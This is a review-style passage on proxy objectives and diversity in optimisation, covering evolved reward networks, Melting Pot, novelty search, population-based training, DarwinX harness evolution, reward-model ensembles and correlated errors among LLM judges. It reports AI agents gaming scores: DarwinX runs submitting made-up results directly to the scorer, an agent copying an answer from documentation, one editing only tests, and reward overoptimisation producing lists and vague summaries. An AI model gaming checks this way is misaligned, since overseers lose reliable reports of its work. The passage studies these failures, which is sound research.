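A designer can also evolve the motives instead of choosing them by hand. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) did this in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* with a population of 50 agents, which played Cleanup or Harvest (a similar apple game) in groups of five. Each agent learned from its own reward plus the output of a small *reward network*, which took all five players' recent rewards as input. Reinforcement learning trained the policies, while evolution copied and mutated the reward networks over a longer period. The researchers varied how they grouped the players and which criterion they used to select the networks.

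| Reward network | Selected for | Grouping of players | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Random | Total near 0 in Cleanup, about 400 in Harvest |
| None | – | By cooperativeness | No improvement |
| One per agent | The agent's own reward | Random | No improvement in Cleanup, moderate improvement in Harvest |
| One per agent | The agent's own reward | By cooperativeness | High totals in both games |
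| Same for all five players | The group's total reward | Random | High totals in both games |

In the public-goods game, a player who keeps its unit ends with exactly 1 more than a contributor in the same group, so selection on individual reward in random groups favours selfish motives. If contributors are grouped only with each other, they get 2 each, while players who keep their units get 1 each in their own groups. Contributors now earn more, so sorting the players has made individual reward a better proxy for the group's welfare.

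Sorting agents requires a reliable sign of who is cooperative. Wang, Hughes and colleagues used the time an agent spent cleaning in Cleanup, and how far its reward fell below the group's average in Harvest. The Harvest measure would also count a merely clumsy agent as cooperative. Wang, Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that such honest signals are not normally available, which is why they developed the shared network. It requires only the group's total reward, and unlike a difference reward, it doesn't require working out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. However, every agent could see the others' rewards perfectly, which real systems rarely allow.

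The shared-network result also counts against the idea that cooperation needs varied motives. All five players in a game had the same reward network, and they did as well as the sorted groups. In both cases, selection favoured motives that were good for the whole group.

### Testing agents with strangers

Groups that cooperate well in training may do badly when a new agent joins them. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a held-out evaluation for this, called Melting Pot. Agents train together in a game, then play it with a *background population*, a set of agents they did not train with and that the researchers trained to behave in particular ways. In Clean Up, for example, one background agent cleans only if others are cleaning. The original suite has 21 games and more than 80 test scenarios,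 and *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) uses the same procedure.

In some scenarios the tested agents are the majority, which shows whether they still cooperate when a few unfamiliar agents are present. In others they are the minority in a group with its own habits. A *universalisation* test fills every place with copies of one agent to show what would happen if all agents behaved that way. In a game about chemical reactions, agents trained by one method did well together but badly in this test, because some had specialised and relied on others to do the rest.

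Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning methods, once on their own reward and once on the group's average. In versions of the stag hunt and of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, two of the methods reached similar training scores with either reward. But the agents trained on the group's average did much worse in the tests, because they had met only cooperative partners in training and defectors could exploit them. Agents trained on the group's average also did worse overall, but in Clean Up they were the only ones that learned to play significantly better than random. Group reward can therefore correct the proxy among familiar partners without preparing agents for selfish strangers.

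Melting Pot's main score is the average reward of the tested agents, excluding the rewards of the strangers they play with. Whether this matches the true objective depends on whose welfare the designer cares about. Suppose one tested agent joins three strangers who keep their units in the public-goods game. The score is then just that agent's own reward. If it contributes its unit, it scores 0.5 and the whole group gets 5. If it keeps its unit, it scores 1 and the group gets 4.

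Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how the background population fares. On average, that population earned more alongside agents trained on the group's reward, although those agents scored lower on the tests.

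## Evolving populations under a single fitness score

Evolutionary methods rate every member of a population by the same score, called *fitness*. They copy the members that score well, make small random changes to the copies, and repeat. The members may behave very differently, but unless the designer also varies the evaluator, the population has strategy diversity without proxy diversity. Strategy diversity can then help the search find higher scores, but this serves the true objective only if the score ranks the best candidates correctly.

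### Deception and novelty search

A fitness score can correctly identify the finished solution but still be a poor measure of progress towards it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such a problem *deceptive*. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart doesn't free them. The person must first push them together, which seems to make things worse.

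Suppose robots in a maze start 5 metres from the exit and are scored by how close to it they finish. A passage straight ahead stops at a wall 1 metre short of the exit. The open route starts in the opposite direction, through a corner 8 metres from the exit. Selection keeps the robots that finish at the wall and discards those that finish at the corner, although only the corner is on the route to the exit.

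Treating deception as proxy failure is an interpretation, and the test used earlier only partly supports it. If the designer could score each robot by its remaining distance along the open route, the same search would succeed, so closeness has failed as a proxy. But if the designer could only record whether a robot had reached the exit, nearly every robot would score zero and selection could not distinguish among them. In both cases, closeness still identifies the right end result, because a robot at the exit gets the best possible score.

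One common remedy is to keep the population varied while still selecting on the score. In *fitness sharing*, for example, similar candidates compete mainly with each other, which pushes the search into distant regions. Lehman and Stanley note that this can still fail if dead ends are widespread or if candidates with different genes behave alike.

Their own method, *novelty search*, selects behaviours by how much they differ from those the search has already produced, and ignores the goal. Once many robots have ended at the wall, another that ends there scores almost nothing. The first robot to end at the corner is 3 metres from the start and 7 from the wall, so it scores highly and becomes a parent.

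Lehman and Stanley tested this in simulation on a deceptive maze and a two-legged walker. Novelty search solved the maze in significantly fewer trials than evolution that selected for progress towards the goal, and its walkers walked significantly further. The maze result held when they described behaviour in more dimensions. They argue that the search is feasible because many different controllers produce the same behaviour, and that it moves on to complex behaviours because the number of simple ones is limited.

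Novelty search works less well when there are too many new things to try. *Evolutionary Algorithms using Combined Objective and Novelty*, a student paper, describes experiments in mazes without outer walls, where a robot can always reach somewhere new by wandering away. It reports that novelty search can take too long in such large spaces, and that mixing novelty with progress towards the goal was more efficient than either alone. After any novelty search, somebody also needs the goal to choose which of the new behaviours to use.

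### The MAP-Elites archive

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, combines variety with a score by keeping an archive in the form of a grid:

1. The designer picks some features of behaviour, such as where a robot ends up, and divides their range into cells.
2. The algorithm tests some random candidates and puts each in the cell that matches its behaviour. If two belong in the same cell, only the higher-scoring one stays.
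3. It picks an occupied cell at random, copies the candidate there and changes the copy slightly.
4. It tests the copy, which takes the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or its occupant has a lower score.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 many times and returns the whole grid of *elites*, the best candidate found for each kind of behaviour.

In the maze, each square metre of floor could be a cell. A robot at the wall can't displace one at the corner, even with a much better score, because robots in different cells don't compete. The robot at the corner remains available as a parent, and a small change to it may produce a robot that gets further along the open route.

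The grid protects variety from selection, but it doesn't correct the score. If the cells held sales pitches sorted by length and tone, and the score came from the simulated audience that favours invented figures, the archive would tend to fill with pitches of every length and tone that contain invented figures. This broad search may also find flaws in the score that a narrower one would miss.

An archive can still help if one of its features happens to correlate with the error. If the designer also sorted pitches by the number of figures in them, the grid would keep some pitches without figures. But choosing one of those over a higher-scoring pitch requires a judgement other than the score.

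### Population-based training

Population-based training, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, produced some of the Overcooked agents described earlier. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. Agents train in parallel, each with its own *hyperparameters* (settings such as the size of each learning step). At regular intervals, the method ranks the agents by score and replaces the bottom quarter with copies of the top quarter. It then multiplies the copies' hyperparameters by 0.8 or 1.25, chosen at random.

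Copying can remove variety quickly. Suppose that one of 32 agents and its descendants always rank at the top, and the method copies each agent in the top quarter once per round. The family grows from 1 agent to 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and then 32, so after six rounds every agent has the same ancestor. The longer runs in the study had about a thousand rounds. Changing the hyperparameters restores some variety, but not the policies that the discarded agents had learned.

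Frequent selection also favours settings that raise the score early. Doulazmi and colleagues treat this as a problem of proxies, and argue that "the best proxy for long-term performance is long-term performance itself". Smaller learning steps, for example, often raise the score at once because they refine what an agent already does, but they make it harder to discover anything better. In a task with a simulated humanoid, agents can get stuck running on one leg.

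Their variant divides 32 agents into four groups of eight, which apply selection every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million training steps, respectively. Stronger agents from one group can replace weak agents in another. The method copies agents from slower groups whole, but from faster groups it copies what the agents have learned and not their hyperparameters, which may suit only short-term gains. The table gives typical scores over seven runs after a billion steps. Agents in the "no selection" column trained separately with randomly chosen hyperparameters.

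| Task | No selection | Standard method | Four selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

The standard method matched or beat the agents without selection in most tasks after 50 million steps, but was behind them in four of the five after a billion. Doulazmi and colleagues then gave every agent the same fixed hyperparameters to isolate the effect of copying learned behaviour. The standard method still fell behind in some tasks, which they attribute to lost diversity. But copying helped in HalfCheetah and Walker2D, because it spread lucky discoveries through the population.

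Part of the variant's advantage comes from slower selection. When the researchers ran the standard method at each of the slower rates, most of these versions also beat the agents without selection, though the best rate differed between tasks. All these comparisons use the same reward, so they show that the variant corrects for judging agents too early, but not whether it helps when the reward itself is wrong.

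In *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026) prove that, in a mathematical model of population-based training, the population's average hyperparameters approach the fittest setting at an exponential rate, provided that this setting is unique and selection is strong enough. The fittest setting is the one with the highest expected score under the measure used for selection, so this theorem too guarantees success only on the proxy.

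### DarwinX and the software around a language model

Several recent systems evolve language-model agents by changing the *harness*, the software around the model, while leaving the model itself unchanged. The harness includes the agent's instructions, tools, notes and sequence of steps. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) keeps an archive of agents that rewrite their own code, and new versions can branch off from older agents as well as from the current best. *DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Darwin Gödel Machine changes one parent at a time, so lineages that solve different tasks never combine.

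Their system, DarwinX, adds a way to merge harnesses. A new harness can enter the search if its solve rates rise in total and its losses on individual tasks stay within a tolerance. Suppose the parent solves task A in three of three attempts and task B in one of three, while the child solves A in two of three and B in all three. The child's total rises by 1/3 and its solve rate on A falls by 1/3, so it can enter if the tolerance allows a loss of that size. The archive keeps even variants that do worse overall, because they may solve a task no other variant can. DarwinX tries to merge variants that solve different tasks, and keeps the result only if it solves every task that any of its parents solved.

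Zhang and colleagues tested this on TerminalWorld, a set of command-line tasks for agents. They evolved the harness on 94 tasks and tested it on 41 others. The score on the subset of training tasks used for selection rose from 0.505 to 1.000, but the final system solved only 28 of the 41 held-out tasks (68.3 per cent). They call the training score a proxy and say the search overfitted it.

The 31.7-point gap between these two scores compares different tasks, so the change in each score is more informative. The unevolved agent scored 50.5 per cent on the training subset and 61.0 per cent on the held-out tasks, so evolution added 49.5 points to the training score but only 7.3 to the held-out score. To the extent that the held-out tasks measure the true objective, evolution improved it much less than the proxy but did not make it worse.

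| Agent | Model | Held-out tasks solved, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Unevolved | Opus 4.8 | 25 |
| Four evolved specialists | Opus 4.8 | 24, 25, 26 and 27 |
| Merged system | Opus 4.8 | 28 |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.8 | 27 |
| Unevolved | GPT-5.5 | 20 |
| Evolved | GPT-5.5 | 23 |
| Terminus-2 | GPT-5.5 | 25 |

The four specialists solved overlapping but different sets of tasks. Because the merged system beat them all, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the held-out gain came from keeping a diverse population, and call this direct evidence for the archive. But the merged system solved only one more task than the best specialist, and each system had only one attempt per task. Zhang and colleagues compare systems with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that exactly one of two systems solved. The test gives p = 1.0 for the merged system's one-task lead over Claude Code, a commercial coding agent,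 and gives the same value for any one-task lead, including the one over the best specialist. Even the three-task gain over the unevolved agent has a p-value of 0.45.

The claim also needs a comparison with DarwinX run without its archive, which Zhang and colleagues don't report. They acknowledge that the benefit of merging over a single line of descent still needs a controlled test. A separate harness from before the TerminalWorld search also solved 28 of the held-out tasks, so reaching that number didn't require this search. The result is compatible with a benefit from diversity but provides very little evidence for one.

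The results are weaker with the second model, GPT-5.5. The evolved agent solved fewer tasks than Terminus-2, a general-purpose agent included for comparison. It solved three more than the unevolved agent, but infrastructure faults caused three of the unevolved agent's failures and one of the evolved agent's. Without those faults, the gain could have been anywhere from zero to four tasks.

DarwinX made its largest gain on WebArena-Infinity, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser. It evolved on 300 artificial tasks scored by a language model, and its success rate on 1,260 separate test tasks, scored by fixed programs, rose from 43.5 to 93.0 per cent. DarwinX repeatedly tried merging variants but rejected every merge, so the improvements accumulated along one short line of descent. The gain is strong evidence that evolving a harness can help, even when the training and test scores come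 from different evaluators, but it doesn't show that diversity was necessary.

Evolution also reduced gaming of the score on this benchmark. Zhang and colleagues checked about 99 per cent of the test runs for illegitimate shortcuts, such as sending a made-up result straight to the scoring system. They found shortcuts in 293 runs by the unevolved agent and 17 by the evolved one, and counted all of these runs as failures. The evolved agent had instructions to work out what the task required and to verify the result before finishing. The researchers caution that guards built into the software may also have contributed to the drop.

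The researchers found one confirmed shortcut among 370 successful runs on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1. After its own research had failed, the agent read the answer in the task's published documentation. The researchers also decided not to evolve agents on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, because the score available during the search measured whether an agent finished its run rather than whether it fixed the bug. Avoiding an unsuitable proxy like this doesn't require a diverse population.

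### Using what the rest of the population has tried

An archive is useful only if something uses the differences in it. In *The View from Nowhere*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the difference between evolved coding agents goes unused. They studied an existing method, Group-Evolving Agents, in which small groups of parents share their records. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the best agent solved an average of 70.0 per cent, but 84.2 per cent were solved by at least one agent in the population.

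Their own method, *population-centred evolution*, compares every available record of a task before it changes an agent. In one case, it examined 17 attempts at the same software bug. Six had solved it, ten had submitted nothing, and one had changed only the tests. The comparison showed that an agent could finish without checking whether it had produced a fix. The next version added that check and a limited number of retries.

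Yan and colleagues compared the two methods using the same models, starting harness and number of generations. On the 60 training tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the best agent scored 75.0 per cent with the new method and 70.0 per cent with the other, while the share of tasks solved by at least one agent was nearly the same. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, the best agent scored 99.4 per cent with the new method and 85.6 per cent with the other, although every task was solved by at least one agent in each population. The new method therefore did better mainly by using what its population had found. It also used 36 per cent fewer tokens on SWE-bench Verified and 59 per cent fewer on Polyglot.

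The improvement carried over to held-out tasks. The overall Polyglot scores of 96.7 and 90.8 per cent imply success rates of about 97 and 90 per cent on the 165 tasks that evolution never used. Proxy and held-out performance were therefore similar on Polyglot, unlike in TerminalWorld.

However, the share of tasks solved by a whole population can exaggerate its diversity, because an agent may solve a task by luck. Yan and colleagues ran the best Polyglot agent from the older method five times. It solved 92 per cent of the 60 training tasks on average, and every task at least once. Five runs of one agent therefore covered as many tasks as the entire population it came from. The best agent from the new method dropped from 100 per cent during the search to 96 per cent over five further runs, as expected from regressional failure.

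Further tests on Polyglot suggest that comparing results across the population made the difference. Versions that did this reached 98.3 to 100 per cent during the search, while versions that analysed only the parents, or received a separate summary of each agent, reached 90.0 to 93.3 per cent. Access to every agent's record was therefore not enough without a comparison between them. This supports the premise that something has to use the population's differences, but all the agents competed on the same tests, so the study doesn't show what would happen if those tests rewarded the wrong behaviour.

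### A team and a single agent with the same search budget

Comparisons between groups and single agents also need to account for computation, because a team that uses three times as much may win for that reason and not because its members differ. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) gave a team and a single agent about the same number of model calls for evolution. The team consisted of a planner, an executor that acted, and a critic that stepped in when progress stalled. All three roles used the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and evolution changed only their instructions.

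On 134 held-out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment, the unevolved single agent succeeded in 65.7 per cent, the evolved single agent in 75.4 per cent and the evolved team in 76.9 per cent. The team completed two more tasks than the evolved single agent, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.80), and after evolution it used 1.8 times as many model calls per task. On WebShop, an online shopping benchmark, the team scored 0.185 and the evolved single agent 0.245, which was also not a statistically significant difference.

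The extra roles contributed little. Evolution left the planner's and critic's added instructions empty, and the planner's advice changed the executor's action only 14 per cent of the time. The search budget was part of the problem. The team used more calls per attempt, so it completed only 64 practice attempts, compared with 132 for the single agent. But when Dylan and colleagues allowed both the same number of attempts, which gave the team more computation, the two systems tied at 73.9 per cent.

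The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit. A rough calculation from the ALFWorld results puts the team's true advantage between −4 and +7 percentage points. Results also vary by chance from one search to another. A second run that evolved only the executor solved three fewer tasks than the first, a larger difference than the team's lead. The experiment is also a weak test of diversity because one small model played all three roles. Dylan and colleagues suggest that larger models, or a different model for each role, might let the roles specialise more.

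## Using several imperfect evaluators instead of one

Proxy diversity means using several evaluators in the hope that they make different mistakes. It is meant to correct errors in the score, which varied strategies alone can't do. Most of the evidence comes from language models trained on human preferences.

People can't rate every answer a language model writes during training, so developers use a reward model instead. This is usually a language model that outputs a number rather than text. Developers train it on pairs of answers to give a higher score to the one people preferred. They then optimise against its scores in two main ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the score serves as the reward, and training changes the language model itself.

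### Over-optimising a single reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the 2022 study in which too much optimisation made answers worse, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of them.

They measured the amount of optimisation by a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the original and the optimised model. (KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ.) For best-of-n sampling, the change in the gold score followed the formula

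gold score = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gold score then peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking from about 150 answers. It returns to its starting level at d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

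Larger reward models and more preference data both improved the gold score, though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original study found no explicit law for the effect of data quantity. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

Some newer methods train the language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization still occurs with these methods and fits the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning, with GPT-4 judging quality.

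### Mean, minimum and disagreement

An *ensemble* is a set of reward models that score the same answers. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores. The first takes the mean, and the second takes the minimum. The third penalizes disagreement between the models by subtracting λ times the variance from the mean, where the designer chooses λ.

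The rules can choose different answers. In this invented example, three evaluators score three answers to the same question, and λ is 0.5.

| Answer | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and plain | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Contains an invented statistic | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Long and off the point | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |

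If only the first two answers are available, the mean ranks the one with the invented statistic higher because two evaluators overrate it. The minimum and the disagreement penalty both rank the accurate answer higher. But when the long answer is added, every rule ranks it first, because all three evaluators overrate it and they don't disagree.

Taking the minimum score protects the designer as long as at least one evaluator doesn't overrate the bad answer. But it would also reject an excellent but unusual answer, which could get the same scores of 9, 9 and 3 if the third evaluator failed to recognise its quality. The designer couldn't distinguish the two cases using the scores alone.

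### Reward models that differ only in fine-tuning

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in a setting like the 2022 study, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models, all built from the same pretrained language model and trained on the same preferences. They differed only in the random initial values of the output layer and the order of the training data. In half of the comparisons, the researchers mislabelled 25 per cent of the preferences to imitate disagreement among human raters.

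With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent over a single reward model, and by up to about 75 per cent with mislabelled data. Over-optimisation did not occur in either case with the minimum or the disagreement penalty, but it did occur with the mean when the data was mislabelled.

Over-optimisation was harder to control with reinforcement learning. The minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced it, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Adding that penalty eliminated over-optimisation without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and performance suffered.

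Disagreement among ensemble members helps explain these results. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5 times during reinforcement learning on their mean score, but only by about 20 per cent when training penalised that variance. Training on the mean apparently produced answers that some members overrated. Adding a fourth member helped noticeably, but a fifth usually added little.

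### Reward models that differ from pretraining onwards

Evaluators built from the same pretrained model may share its blind spots. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this by pretraining five language models at each of three sizes. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which set their starting values and the sample of text they learned from. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

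On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy at predicting preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they often disagreed when used for optimisation. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different summaries more than half the time. Similar accuracy on ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence that two evaluators will agree on the unusual cases that optimisation finds.

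The next comparison used best-of-n sampling and ensembles that averaged the scores of five reward models. It used a larger reward model to measure how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model.

| Evaluator used to pick the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

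The judge had been trained on the same preference data as the models it judged, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data. Ensembles of separately pretrained models again did significantly better on summaries. On a second task, helpful dialogue, both kinds of ensemble beat a single reward model, but the difference between them was not significant.

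In reinforcement learning, over-optimisation was most common with single reward models and least common with separately pretrained ensembles. But even these ensembles failed to prevent five habits. In the dialogue task, about 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data were lists. After training, the share was roughly 50 per cent for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

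These are real cases of the long answer in the invented example. If the training data slightly favor a feature, every reward model can favor it strongly when scoring answers far outside those data. The models then make the same mistake with little disagreement, so penalizing disagreement does little to prevent it.

Eisenstein and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion than Coste and colleagues, and attribute part of the difference to their use of human preference data. The artificial setting may also hide errors that the gold reward model shares with the proxies. If the gold model gives lists as much extra credit as the proxies do, adding lists counts as an improvement.

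Later methods that rely on disagreement have the same limit. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that reduces the reward wherever an ensemble's members, or a set of simulated human annotators, disagree. The paper reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer reward-hacking incidents in simple simulated environments. However, the method assumes that the proxy's errors grow with disagreement, which was not the case for the lists.

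### Preparing for every reward that fits the proxy

Five trained reward models represent only a few of the possible true objectives. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead take the minimum over every reward function that has a given correlation r with the proxy. They measure the correlation on the behaviour of a *reference policy*, typically an existing one that the designer wants to improve. They then train a policy to maximize this minimum.

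The search over infinitely many reward functions turns out to have an exact solution. Any reward function in the set consists of a part that follows the proxy, with weight r, and a part unrelated to it, with weight √(1 − r²). In the worst case, the unrelated part penalises exactly the changes that the new policy has made. If both rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the worst possible change in the true reward is

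r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²),

where p is the new policy's average proxy reward and χ² measures how far its behaviour has moved from the reference policy's.

Suppose a new policy has p = 1 and χ² = 2. With r = 0.9, the true reward rises by at least 0.46, but with r = 0.4 it could fall by 0.52. If the policy moves further away, to χ² = 5, without earning more proxy reward, the guaranteed gain at r = 0.9 shrinks to 0.03. A weakly correlated proxy therefore justifies only small departures from behaviour the designer already knows.

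The guarantee depends on r, which the designer usually doesn't know. It also fails if the new policy does things the reference policy never does, because the correlation gives no information about their true value. Liu and colleagues use a trained network to estimate how far behaviour has moved, and found that training it more thoroughly made the results more robust.

The researchers compared their method with an earlier one that optimises a single proxy and penalises departures from the reference policy. Across simulations that included traffic control, a pandemic and glucose monitoring, the new method had better worst-case returns and competitive true returns. The better worst-case returns are partly a result of the design, since the method optimises the worst case and the researchers chose r to maximise it. In a version for language models, a reward-model ensemble raised the true return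 only slightly above the reference policy's and had a lower worst-case return than the new method. The true reward in that test was a language model's score.

Liu and colleagues also restricted the set to weighted sums of known features, such as commuting time and acceleration in the traffic simulation. This made the worst-case reward easier to interpret and improved results within that smaller set. But the advantage shrank when the test used features missing from training, so narrowing the set helps only if it still contains the true objective.

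### Agents with several needs

All these methods combine their evaluators into one score before the agent learns from it. Dulberg and colleagues (2023), whose experiments Braganza and colleagues cited, instead kept the scores separate during learning. They compared a single learner with an agent made of modules, each with its own need.

Separate modules can help an agent adapt when its environment changes. Suppose an agent needs food and water, and the only source of water dries up. In a modular agent, the water module has to learn a new route, but what the food module has learned remains valid. A single learner that has estimated only the combined value of each place may have to revise all those estimates.

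The modules still share one body, so some rule has to decide between them when the food module favours left and the water module favours right. If that rule ranks the options consistently, it is equivalent to a single scale, as Braganza and colleagues argued. The comparison is also better evidence about learning than about proxy failure. Keeping needs separate may help an agent satisfy them, but it can't correct a need that the designer specified wrongly or left out.

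### How often language models make the same mistakes

If separate pretraining makes evaluators more independent, a designer might go further and use language models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how different such models are by checking how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. If each question had three wrong options and the models chose among them at random, they would choose the same one a third of the time.

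| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs of models from the same company agreed on errors 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs with the same base architecture did so 7.6 points more often. More accurate models also agreed on errors more often, even after the researchers controlled for shared companies and architectures. Choosing the most accurate models as evaluators can therefore reduce the independence that several evaluators should provide.

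The figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't estimate the error correlation ρ in the averaging formula, which also depends on how often one model is wrong where the other is right. Some agreement may also come from the questions. One wrong option may be much more tempting than the rest, or the official answer may be mistaken, in which case good models would choose the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

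Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by having language models rank applicants, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of its list. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none, roughly what five or six independent random rankings would produce. Some of this agreement between models is appropriate, since an unsuitable applicant should do badly everywhere.

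Based on these findings, Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) warns that when several AI reviewers share a blind spot, their failure looks the same as successful confirmation. The institute recommends treating unanimous agreement on ambiguous or novel cases as a possible warning sign, and using human review and rule-based checks alongside judges with different training histories.

### Judges that resemble the models they judge

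Shared errors also distort the scores that one language model gives another. In a further test, Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, with its answers as the answer key for the rest. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because wrong answers that matched the judge's counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost marks when they correctly answered questions the judge got wrong.

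Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the effect with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure compares their agreement with what chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 64 per cent of questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3 per cent, so chance agreement is about 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, their similarity is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible above chance, which is 0.147/0.347, or about 0.42. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.

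Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Each judge's scores correlated strongly with how similar the models were to it, at 0.84 on average. This is partly because more accurate models tend to be more similar to good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice version the Qwen model's accuracy was 41 per cent and the Llama model's was 51 per cent.

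Using a different model as judge is therefore not enough if it makes the same mistakes. Differences between models also help when one trains on another's labels. In 12 pairs of a weak teacher and a stronger student, students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their teachers.

Goel and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. Both studies used models since surpassed by newer ones. Neither can show whether the trend has continued, but if it has, today's strongest judges are less independent than these figures suggest.

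### Choosing one answer or blending them all

Diverse models can also work as a team that combines their separate answers into one. Earlier studies gave conflicting results on whether a mixed team does better than copies of one model. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, suggest that this depends on how the team combines its answers.

They describe a selection method by its quality s, which is 0 if it does no better than a random pick and 1 if it always finds the best answer. The expected quality of the result is then

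s × quality of the best answer + (1 − s) × average quality.

Suppose three models write answers worth 7, 6 and 5 points on average, for a team average of 6. Different models do best on different tasks, so the best answer to each task is worth 8 on average. If the team were instead three copies of the strongest model, and their answers to each task were equally good, it would average 7 under any selection method. The mixed team beats that only if s, the share of the gap between the average and best answers that the selector recovers, is above (7 − 6)/(8 − 6), or 0.5. Below that, diversity lowers the quality of the result.

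Maryanskyy and colleagues tested this on 42 tasks, from debugging code to writing fiction. They compared each team's final answer with a single answer from Claude Opus, so a win rate of 0.5 means the team was no better. In the first, second and fourth rows of the table, a panel of three language models selected the team's final answer. The same panel judged the comparisons for the first column of win rates, and two language models that took no part in selection judged them for the second.

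| Team | Method | Win rate, selection panel | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different strong models | Panel selects | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Two strong models and a weaker one | Panel selects | 0.929 | 0.726 |
| Three different strong models | Members vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Three copies of Claude Opus | Panel selects | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Three different strong models | One model blends the answers | 0.179 | 0.312 |

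The mixed teams won more often than the baseline only when the panel selected an answer. Three copies of Claude Opus gave the panel no meaningfully different answers to choose from, and the independent judges rated every comparison involving that team a tie. The benefit of diversity was lost when the team's own members voted, and blending the answers produced a worse result than using a single one.

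Averaging scores can cancel independent errors, but a text that combines three arguments may contradict itself or weaken the best one. DarwinX's strict test for merged agents guarded against such losses.

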